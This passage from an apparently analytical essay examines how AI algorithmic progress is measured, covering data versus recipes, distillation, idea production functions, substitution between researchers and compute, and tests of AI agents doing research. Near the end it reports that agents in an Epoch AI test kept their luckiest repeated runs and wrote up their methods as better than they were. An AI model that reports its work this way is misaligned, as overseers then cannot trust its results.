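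Spending of this kind is an input. A laboratory that pays for twice as many expert answers is using more labour with the same method. A better way of selecting text is an idea, because anyone who knows it can apply it to the next dataset. Many improvements involve both. Expert-designed training environments were of little use to language models before developers learned to train the models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That method is also of little use without the environments, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them.

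Millidge's argument applies less well to estimates based on loss, because better training data only slightly improves a model's predictions of a fixed collection of text. Depending on the version of the MIT ablation study, changes other than data account for 80% to 90%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. In a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, a co-author stressed that the MIT study's results concern loss and do not explain improvements in capability more broadly. Benchmark estimates may be higher than loss-based ones partly because they include the benefit of data that developers chose with the skills being tested in mind.

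### Old recipes on new data

Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests.

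Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Changing the recipe and the data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent gains would have multiplied to about 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because separate effects for recipe and data explain 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. But the compute savings must still overlap, as the savings from individual components did in the ablation experiments, so the two-thirds share is only approximate.

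The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which came from pages linked on Reddit. Patel and Han suggest that the extra variety did little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Different data would probably work better for tests of coding or problem-solving.

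They doubt that the split would be the same at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected data, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design also matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, which small experiments can't show. Most of the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, so this source of progress will eventually run out unless synthetic data can replace it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also treats data as a crucial input, but argues that shortages probably wouldn't stop AI progress from accelerating.

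### Five kinds of progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress in language models into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, training rules | Under 10-fold since 2018, besides the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer inputs | Methods that save memory on long texts | Important, but no figure |
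| Engineering for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Large at first, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert answers, filtering, distillation | Important, but no general figure |
| New abilities | Reasoning, following instructions, images | Not measurable as efficiency |

The first category amounts to about 30% a year, far below the rates in most recent estimates. The third can't grow exponentially for long, because a company can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Byrnes also warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of its total chip capacity that it uses falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that double counting explains part of a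 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress is about fourfold a year.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open-source project that can match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, so the cost fell about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8, but he chose these factors to multiply to 600 and did not measure them separately. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

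Some commenters thought Byrnes underestimated the contribution of algorithms. One listed many newer methods that the MIT ablation experiments did not test, including an optimiser called Muon that may be worth a factor of two on its own. A co-author of the MIT study replied that it covered only the period up to mid-2023. Others noted that the experiments were too small to show the full benefit of methods that work best at scale.

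Another objection was that new abilities can count as efficiency gains. If a small model trained to reason matches a much larger one without that training, the ratio of their compute is a compute-equivalent gain. This is a good objection for any skill the larger model can reach, but it fails where no amount of compute would have given the old method the skill, as with the problems that only new mathematical solvers could solve.

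The commenter who listed the newer methods pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 and matched them on a common-sense test. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody has trained these models on each other's data, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from data or algorithms.

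### Compute hidden in data

When developers distil a model, the usual compute figures include the small student but not the large teacher it learned from. In an example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. On the usual figures, this looks like an efficiency gain of about 33-fold.

Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of the original compute, so the gain disappears. A teacher can have many students, however. If n students share the cost of the teacher equally, and each also uses a fraction s of the teacher's compute, then

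gain = 1/(s + 1/n)

With s at 0.03, the gain is about eightfold for ten students and 25-fold for 100. Distillation is therefore a more valuable idea the more often developers reuse each teacher. Synthetic data raises the same issue, since the model that generates it may have taken far more compute to train than the model that learns from it.

Byrnes and a commenter on his post disagreed about whether distillation can keep producing gains. The commenter argued that it gives a single improvement, after which small models improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that better teachers allow ever smaller students to reach any given score, and he thinks this explains most of the threefold annual fall in the cost of running models. The two positions are compatible, because small models may improve no faster than large ones, but the compute they need for a fixed score keeps falling while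 the uncounted compute used for their teachers grows.

The evidence that distillation has a large effect is weaker for frontier models. The Rosetta Stone paper found sixfold progress a year when it excluded models known to be distilled and fivefold when it included them, so known cases of distillation do not explain the result. But companies often don't disclose how they made their training data, and even a frontier model may have learned partly from an earlier one.

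### What remains after counting data and teachers

Suppose a forecaster wants to treat data spending and teachers' compute as inputs. If a laboratory minimises its costs, growth accounting gives a way to value data. When data spending is a fraction s of compute spending, 1% more data is worth as much as s% more compute. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then

residual = Δb/k − s·g_data − g_hidden

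Here Δb/k is 1.77, from the Rosetta Stone estimate, and g_data is the growth rate of data spending. The last term, g_hidden, is the growth rate of the ratio of all the compute behind a model, including its share of its teachers' training, to the compute researchers usually count. All rates are logarithmic.

Millidge thinks data spending may be growing three- to fourfold a year but doesn't have enough evidence to be sure. The table assumes 3.5-fold growth. It also compares a constant ratio of total to counted compute with one that rises by an arbitrarily chosen 50% each year.

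| Data spending as a share of compute spending | Efficiency growth, constant ratio | Efficiency growth, ratio rising by half each year |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 5.9-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 10% | 5.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 50% | 3.1-fold | 2.1-fold |

Teacher models affect the measured growth rate of efficiency only if developers rely on them more over time. If the compute behind every model were always twice what researchers counted, they would misestimate the level of efficiency but not its growth rate. Counting data spending barely changes the measured rate if that spending is 10% of compute spending, but cuts the rate almost in half if it is 50%. That calculation still treats higher pay for experts as if it bought more data.

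Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on the forecast. A company trying to catch up can leave it out if someone else has already paid for it. A forecaster who wants to know what happens when compute growth slows across the industry has to include it, because the next generation of teacher models would also be smaller than expected.

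## Research effort as the source of ideas

Most of the estimates so far treat methods as improving with time, at a rate such as threefold or sixfold a year. But researchers have to find these better methods, and AI companies have been hiring more researchers and giving them more compute. If this growing effort drives the progress, progress would slow once the effort stopped growing, even if the researchers were as good as ever.

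Economists describe the link with an idea production function, a formula relating the rate of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found. The usual version, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency (for AI, algorithmic efficiency), dA/dt is the amount it increases per year, and R is research effort, in units chosen so that no separate constant is needed.

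The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas to current effort, so doubling R multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = R^λ·A^(−β)

Each doubling of A therefore divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^β. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth shrinks over time. If λ and β are both zero, efficiency grows at a constant rate regardless of research effort, as in a scaling law with a time trend.

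### What steady growth reveals

Suppose effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates. Since g_A is constant, R^λ·A^(−β) must be constant too, so the growth of the first factor has to cancel the decline of the second:

λ·g_R = β·g_A

λ/β = g_A/g_R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the long-run percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the returns to research are 1.

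We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from a history of steady growth, but not their separate values. The same history fits whether both are 0.5 or both are 1. But if a laboratory suddenly doubled its research effort, the pace of progress would immediately rise 1.41-fold if both were 0.5 and twofold if both were 1.

Under steady growth, ln(A) rises in fixed proportion to ln(R), so the benefit of extra effort cancels the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A researcher can measure either one separately only when the growth rate of effort changes, so that R moves before A has time to follow. The table starts from a history in which A and R both tripled every year, and gives the factor by which efficiency would then rise.

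| Research effort from now on | First year, λ = β = 0.5 | First year, λ = β = 1 | Three years, λ = β = 0.5 | Three years, λ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 3.0 | 3.0 | 27 | 27 |
| Doubles at once, then keeps tripling | 4.1 | 5.0 | 48 | 53 |
| Stops growing | 2.4 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 4.3 |

Even a sudden doubling of effort would be hard to learn from. In the first year, efficiency rises 4.1-fold in one case and fivefold in the other, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of algorithmic efficiency. The difference then shrinks, because efficiency in both cases approaches twice the level it would otherwise have reached. A halt in the growth of effort is more informative, because the two cases keep diverging.

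### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. In every industry it examines, the number of researchers rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

Their best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes their rounded figure of 7% a year for the resulting fall in research productivity.

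Whenever growth is constant, research productivity falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, so a steep fall doesn't mean that returns to research are low. Chip density that doubles every two years grows by about 35% a year in logarithmic terms, and dividing that by 7% growth in research effort gives returns of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' data show productivity growing by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, which gives returns of 0.27.

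According to the OECD, the dispute over these results is largely about whether they use the right measure of research productivity. Suppose a team raises a technology from 100 units to 110 in one year, and years later raises it from 200 to 210 in one year. The growth rate has halved, so the team is half as productive by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but it is equally productive if progress is measured in units added. In the idea production function, β is 1 when the same research effort always adds the same number of units.

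A good reason to use proportional growth for AI is that capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute. A doubling of efficiency therefore adds about the same capability whether efficiency starts low or high.

### Fitting the function to data

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare four ways of estimating the function. The simplest divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, as above. The second is a regression of the form

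ln(g_A) = constant + λ·ln(R) − β·ln(A)

which requires A to rise in every period, since negative numbers have no logarithm. The third adds random variation to the function and finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable (maximum likelihood). The fourth, Bayesian inference, starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data, so it gives an answer even when there are fewer observations than parameters.

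Applying maximum likelihood to Bloom and colleagues' data on American productivity gives estimates of 5.4 for β (standard error 2.5) and 1.3 for λ (standard error 0.8). These estimates are imprecise because productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, which makes 67 years of data about as useful for separating λ from β as three years of uncorrelated data. The ratio λ/β is much better determined, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided λ is positive.

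The data provide only weak evidence that λ is positive. A model in which research effort has no effect fits nearly as well (p = 0.13), and six of 100 refits to resampled data gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. This is a serious problem for ratio estimates, because anyone can divide the growth rates of two rising series, whether or not one causes the other. Erdil and colleagues conclude that readers need independent reasons to believe that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, drove American productivity.

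The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength into computing power saved, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling of compute. They measured effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day on a shared platform. The number of tests was much less closely correlated with efficiency than the number of researchers was with productivity in the American data, so Erdil and colleagues could estimate the two exponents separately, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. Effort also had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004).

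These exponents give returns to research of 0.83, but dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of tests (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times as much. This division is valid only under steady growth. For example, if a project keeps its effort constant from the start, its efficiency still rises, so dividing by zero growth in effort gives infinite returns whatever the true values of λ and β.

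The Stockfish result has two weaknesses. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make effort partly a result of ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no suitable instrument to correct for this. Also, the largest single gain came in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. That idea came partly from neural network research outside the project, which a count of chess tests leaves out.

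For each of four other kinds of software, they had only one overall rate of progress and used Bayesian inference. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The table compares all six cases. The first two ranges are approximations from the standard errors, and the one for American productivity assumes that λ is positive.

| Field | Measure of effort | Returns to research | 90% range | Ratio of growth rates |
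|---|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity | Researchers | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The Bayesian estimates in the last four rows are fairly close to the ratios, but this is a weak check because the starting assumptions make steady growth the typical case, and the ratio is correct under steady growth.

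The ranges also leave out errors in the measured rates of progress. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, assumes that efficiency doubled every two years. Erdil and colleagues took that figure from the usual doubling time for Moore's law, because Fichte and colleagues had said that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. In Fichte and colleagues' experiment, however, software accounted for 30% to 80% of the progress, depending on the order of the upgrades.

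Erdil and colleagues consider ratios acceptable for rough calculations but warn that they can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more. A poor measure of effort affects all four methods, and better statistics can't fix it.

### What counts as effort

No statistical agency records research effort directly. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This removes the effect of rising pay, but it counts a graduate of 1949 and a graduate of 2015 as the same amount of research effort. If a growing field has to recruit less productive people, effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers, and the true returns to effort are higher than the estimate.

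The estimated returns to research also depend on how broadly a field is defined. Progress in chess engines could depend on the few people who write the leading ones or on everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group usually grows faster while a field is young, because it starts from a smaller number. Faster measured growth in effort means lower estimated returns. Bloom and colleagues gave up on several cases because of this problem. For example, the price of light fell because of research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't construct a series that covered all of it. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who argue that the published results, especially the one for Moore's law, would change under other reasonable measures of effort.

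Measures of output can be just as uncertain. China's productivity grew by either 3.6% a year or close to zero between 1978 and 2004, depending on which national income figures an economist uses. With the same research series, the economist would infer positive returns to research from the first figure and almost none from the second.

In AI, a count of researchers leaves out the compute they use for experiments. The computer vision ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If the field's experimental compute had tripled every year, and researchers and compute each had half the weight in total effort, effort would have grown about 2.4-fold a year and the ratio would fall to 1.06.

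### Weighting effort by spending

Cunningham and colleagues count three inputs to research at AI companies: human researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI systems doing research work (K). They combine the growth rates of these inputs into one rate for effort:

g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

Each S is an input's share of research spending. As in national growth accounting, these shares equal the elasticities if the company minimises its costs and returns to scale are constant.

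Assuming constant returns is harmless, because R is an index with no natural unit and λ absorbs any effect of scale. Cost minimisation is a stronger assumption. If a company can't get all the chips it wants at the going price, its last dollar of compute is worth more than its last dollar of salary, and the spending share gives compute too little weight. Even if a company minimises costs, its spending shares can shift as its mix of inputs changes, depending on how easily compute can replace researchers.

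For g_L, Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of staff every year, the top of the range in the estimates they cite. For g_E they also use a tripling, based on growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI chips. They leave out K because they have no figures for its share of spending. Since the two remaining inputs grow at the same rate, any weighted average of them is also a tripling, so the unknown spending shares don't affect the result. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year as well, based on Ho and colleagues' study of language models, the returns to research are

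ln(3)/ln(3) = 1

The spending shares matter when staff and compute grow at different rates. Suppose staff doubled each year, which is the bottom of the range, while experimental compute grew 3.3-fold. If salaries were a third of research spending, effort would grow 2.8-fold a year and the returns would be 1.07. If salaries were two thirds, effort would grow 2.4-fold and the returns would be 1.28.

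Errors in the growth rates probably matter more. The staff figures cover all employees, including those who do no research. The chip figure covers the whole world, but compute at the top laboratories has been growing faster than the total supply. If their experimental compute grew fivefold a year while staff tripled, and compute made up two thirds of the budget, the returns would be 0.76.

Leaving out inference compute was more reasonable before 2025 than it is now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If such inference averaged only 5% of research spending while growing at that pace, and the other inputs kept tripling every year, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Dividing ln(3) by ln(4.5) then gives returns of 0.73, which is probably too low because efficiency growth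 takes time to catch up when effort suddenly starts growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before the surge in inference.

### Carrying over the uncertainty in the residual

Algorithmic progress is measured as a residual, so any error in it carries over directly into the estimated returns to research. The table shows the returns at the original threefold rate and at two rates from Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the best guess of tenfold and the twofold lower end of its range.

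| Algorithmic progress per year | Effort grows 2-fold | Effort grows 3-fold | Effort grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.43 |

With effort tripling every year, the estimate ranges from 0.63 to 2.10. Permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise efficiency by about 55% at the low end and more than fourfold at the high end. The range includes 1, a value that matters in models where AI systems take over the research.

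The growth rates of progress and research effort have to cover the same years and activities. Epoch AI's essay suggests that progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, so tenfold progress may be too high to compare with effort in earlier years. If researchers count gains from better data as output, they should also count the experts who write training examples as effort. If spending on data grew faster than other inputs, leaving it out would make the returns look too high.

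Scale-dependent innovations raise a similar problem, because they make growth in training compute look like the result of research. The essay notes that existing models of research don't allow for this, so they could greatly overstate the importance of research effort. With research effort tripling each year, counting only the scale-independent gains of about 1.1-fold a year implies returns to that effort of just 0.09. That is almost certainly too low, because researchers had to invent the Transformer before anyone could benefit from scaling it up.

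## Researchers and compute as inputs to research

The shares of research spending that go to staff and compute show how much a little more of either would add to research effort. They aren't enough to predict what would happen if a company had a hundred times as many researchers and no extra compute, because that also depends on how well researchers can replace compute.

The relevant measure is again the elasticity of substitution, σ, now between compute and researchers instead of machines and workers. Suppose every experiment needs one researcher and one chip for a week. Extra researchers without chips then add nothing, so the two inputs are perfect complements and σ is zero. Suppose instead that a researcher with pen and paper can work out in a week whatever a chip can find by trial and error in that time. Then only the total number of researchers and chips matters, so they are perfect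 substitutes and σ is infinite.

A standard formula covers the cases in between:

R = [γ·E^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, E is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ·L^(1−γ). The table shows how many times larger R becomes if L grows and E stays fixed, with both starting at 1 and γ at 0.5.

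| σ | Twice the staff | 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |
| Infinite | 1.50 | 5.5 | 51 |

If σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. At a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort. The value of σ therefore matters a lot for forecasts in which AI systems supply vast amounts of research labour, but it makes little difference to a company deciding whether to double its staff.

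### Estimating substitution from wages and chip prices

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies. If a company minimises its costs, its mix of inputs follows

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of one operation of compute. The slope of the line relating compute per employee to the relative wage is σ.

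The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The reported total is 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the listed dates account for only 25. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. Compute prices come from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used.

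Measuring research compute in raw operations gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee, so people and compute look like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that useful experiments may have to grow with the best models, since a method that works in a small network may fail in a model trained with a million times the compute. They therefore measured research compute by the number of full-size training runs it would be enough for, E/T, where T is the compute used to train the company's released models. With this measure, they estimated a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which people and experiments would be perfect complements.

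### Why the unit reverses the answer

A hypothetical company illustrates the reversal. Over a few years, its wages stay the same, its staff doubles, and the price of a computing operation falls to a quarter of its initial level. Its training runs and its total research compute both grow 20-fold.

| Change over the period | Compute in raw operations | Compute in frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
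| Price of one unit | a quarter | 5 times |
| Wage relative to that price | 4 times | a fifth |
| Units per employee | 10 times | half |
| Implied σ | 1.66 | 0.43 |

The price of an operation fell to a quarter of its earlier level, and the company bought ten times as many operations per employee. This looks like substitution towards the cheaper input, with a σ of ln(10)/ln(4) = 1.66. But a full-size experiment now takes 20 times as many operations, so it costs five times as much. The company only halved the number of experiments per employee, as if it could not easily do without them. Measured in experiments, σ is ln(0.5)/ln(0.2) = 0.43.

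In both columns, spending on compute rose 2.5-fold relative to spending on staff. The disagreement is over whether the company chose to spend more because compute had become better value, or was forced to because experiments had become more expensive.

Both estimates depend on a rough assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments is therefore always one third, and all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. A σ of −0.10 shows only that headcount barely moved with relative wages once training compute is held constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

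The paper gives one argument for the frontier version. If raw operations were the right unit, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it does. The argument would be more convincing if the paper used separate measurements of research compute. Because it calculates research compute from training compute, any error in the training figures appears on both sides of the equation, which can lower the estimate of σ even if raw operations are the right unit.

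The gap between the two versions persists in their other tests, although the size of the first estimate varies a lot:

| Test | σ, raw operations | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so changing how they calculate compute prices shifts the estimate from substitutes to mild complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67 and is also compatible with a σ below 1.

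Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI systems could speed up research without more hardware if small experiments are informative enough, but probably couldn't if progress needs experiments near frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still consider it unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute.

### How much compute goes to experiments

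Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to final training runs. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data generation and other research. Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total compute costs with its own estimates of the cost of training the models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

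On these figures, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for other research as for final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of one third. Their ratio apparently comes from a report of $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI notes that the meaning of these categories is unclear. The first may include many experimental runs. If the assumed ratio was always 27 times too low, this would not bias σ, because the constant in the regression would absorb the error, but a true ratio that changed as the companies grew would bias it.

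The large share for experiments shows that AI research uses a lot of compute, but it isn't evidence for either value of σ. Companies would spend heavily on experiments both if compute were a cheap substitute for researchers' time and if researchers could do nothing without it. The sizes of the experiments would be more informative than their total cost. If most of the money goes to thousands of small runs whose results carry over to large models, growth in the size of training runs need not make research more expensive.

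Whitfill and Wu allow for small experiments by multiplying the number of frontier-scale runs by a factor x. If researchers can predict a method's full-scale performance from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A constant x has no effect on σ. But if researchers get better at predicting from small runs, x rises, and the same compute supports a larger number of useful experiments even as frontier models grow.

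### Capital's share of research

Most scientific research uses little capital. In American universities, equipment and software account for about 4% of research spending, rising to 15% in physics. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated an idea production function for deep learning, using 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021. They inferred each research team's skill from its members' publications. They found that a competitive firm doing deep learning research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering.

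Greater dependence on capital can raise long-run growth because capital can grow with the economy, while the number of researchers is limited by population. In their model, technology eventually grows at the rate

g_A = n·(k + l)/(β − k)

where n is population growth, k and l are the elasticities of new ideas to capital and to researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let n be 1% a year, l be 0.4 and β be 0.5. If k is 0.05, capital accounts for 11% of research spending and technology grows by 1% a year. If k is 0.2, capital's share is 33% and growth doubles to 2%. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that using deep learning throughout American research could raise productivity growth to between 1.7 and 2 times its average over the past 70 years.

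That figure is extrapolated from two image-recognition tasks to all of science. A larger network can also score higher without any new idea, so some of the measured contribution of capital may come from ordinary scaling.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, chose a much lower capital share, 0.20, because American research organisations pay about 80% of their value added to employees. With that share, computing power that doubles every two years makes output double only every ten years, which matches the growth of AI papers and patents. But their measures of AI performance doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, which would require a capital share of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 if computing power still doubled every two years. They suggest instead that the computing power available for AI grew faster than their figures for computing as a whole.

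Their formula sets σ at 1, which implies that compute's share of spending stays constant regardless of prices. That share rose in Whitfill and Wu's data, so a share taken from the past, or from other kinds of research, may not be accurate for AI companies now.

### When compute pays for the thinking

AI agents make researchers and compute harder to separate as inputs, because a company can use the same chips to run experiments or to run the agents that design them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. In a later update, OpenAI reported that the median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers.

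OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If σ is 1 and both losses would be equally harmful, then 0.7^γ = 0.6^(1−γ), so γ, the weight on compute, is about 0.59. Agents would then raise a team's research effort by about 23%. The questions were hypothetical, and σ can't be estimated from a single trade-off, but the answers suggest that researchers consider compute at least as important as colleagues.

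METR (2026) compared what people and agents achieve for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour, or $2,500. This amount of labour stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so ideas did not become noticeably harder to find over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

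METR then ran six AI models as agents, spending up to $10,000 on each and starting from a record set in March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speedup. Each further gain cost the agents more, while the human cost per gain stayed level.

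METR summarises this pattern with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people only on budgets below the horizon. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, the horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

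People and agents also used very different mixes of inputs. The two contributors had together set 25 records, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. They reported that a sample of six records took 24 hours of work each. If the rest took as long, compute was only about 7% of their costs. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, partly because METR gave them continuous access to 32 chips, which it considers inefficient. Running many experiments did not make up for the agents' shortage of good ideas. The contest's maintainer said they were mostly "fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

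The human figure leaves out the work behind ideas that contributors took from published research, so it may be too low. The contest is also weak evidence about frontier research, where a single test can take far longer than two minutes. METR tested agents working alone, but a person working with agents might do better than either would alone.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that required more originality. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 chip-hours to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with a human one from a recent paper that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and it achieved only 15% when both methods ran for a similar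 time. Fable 5's method achieved no real gain.

Both models used compute to repeat nearly identical runs and kept the luckiest results, and their write-ups made the methods look better than they were. A company would need researchers to check such work, so using more agents could increase demand for human labour in some parts of research. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the method in training, but they also failed to match it. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

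The test sets a high bar because it compares agents with a successful research project. The NanoGPT contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an ordinary research team with 3,000 chip-hours might have found nothing either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar weakness on two unpublished projects. With six days and thousands of dollars of compute, agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. For now, agents seem to replace researchers' labour much better in engineering than in choosing and judging ideas, so using a single σ for "labour" and compute may hide an important difference.

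### Assigning staff and compute at random

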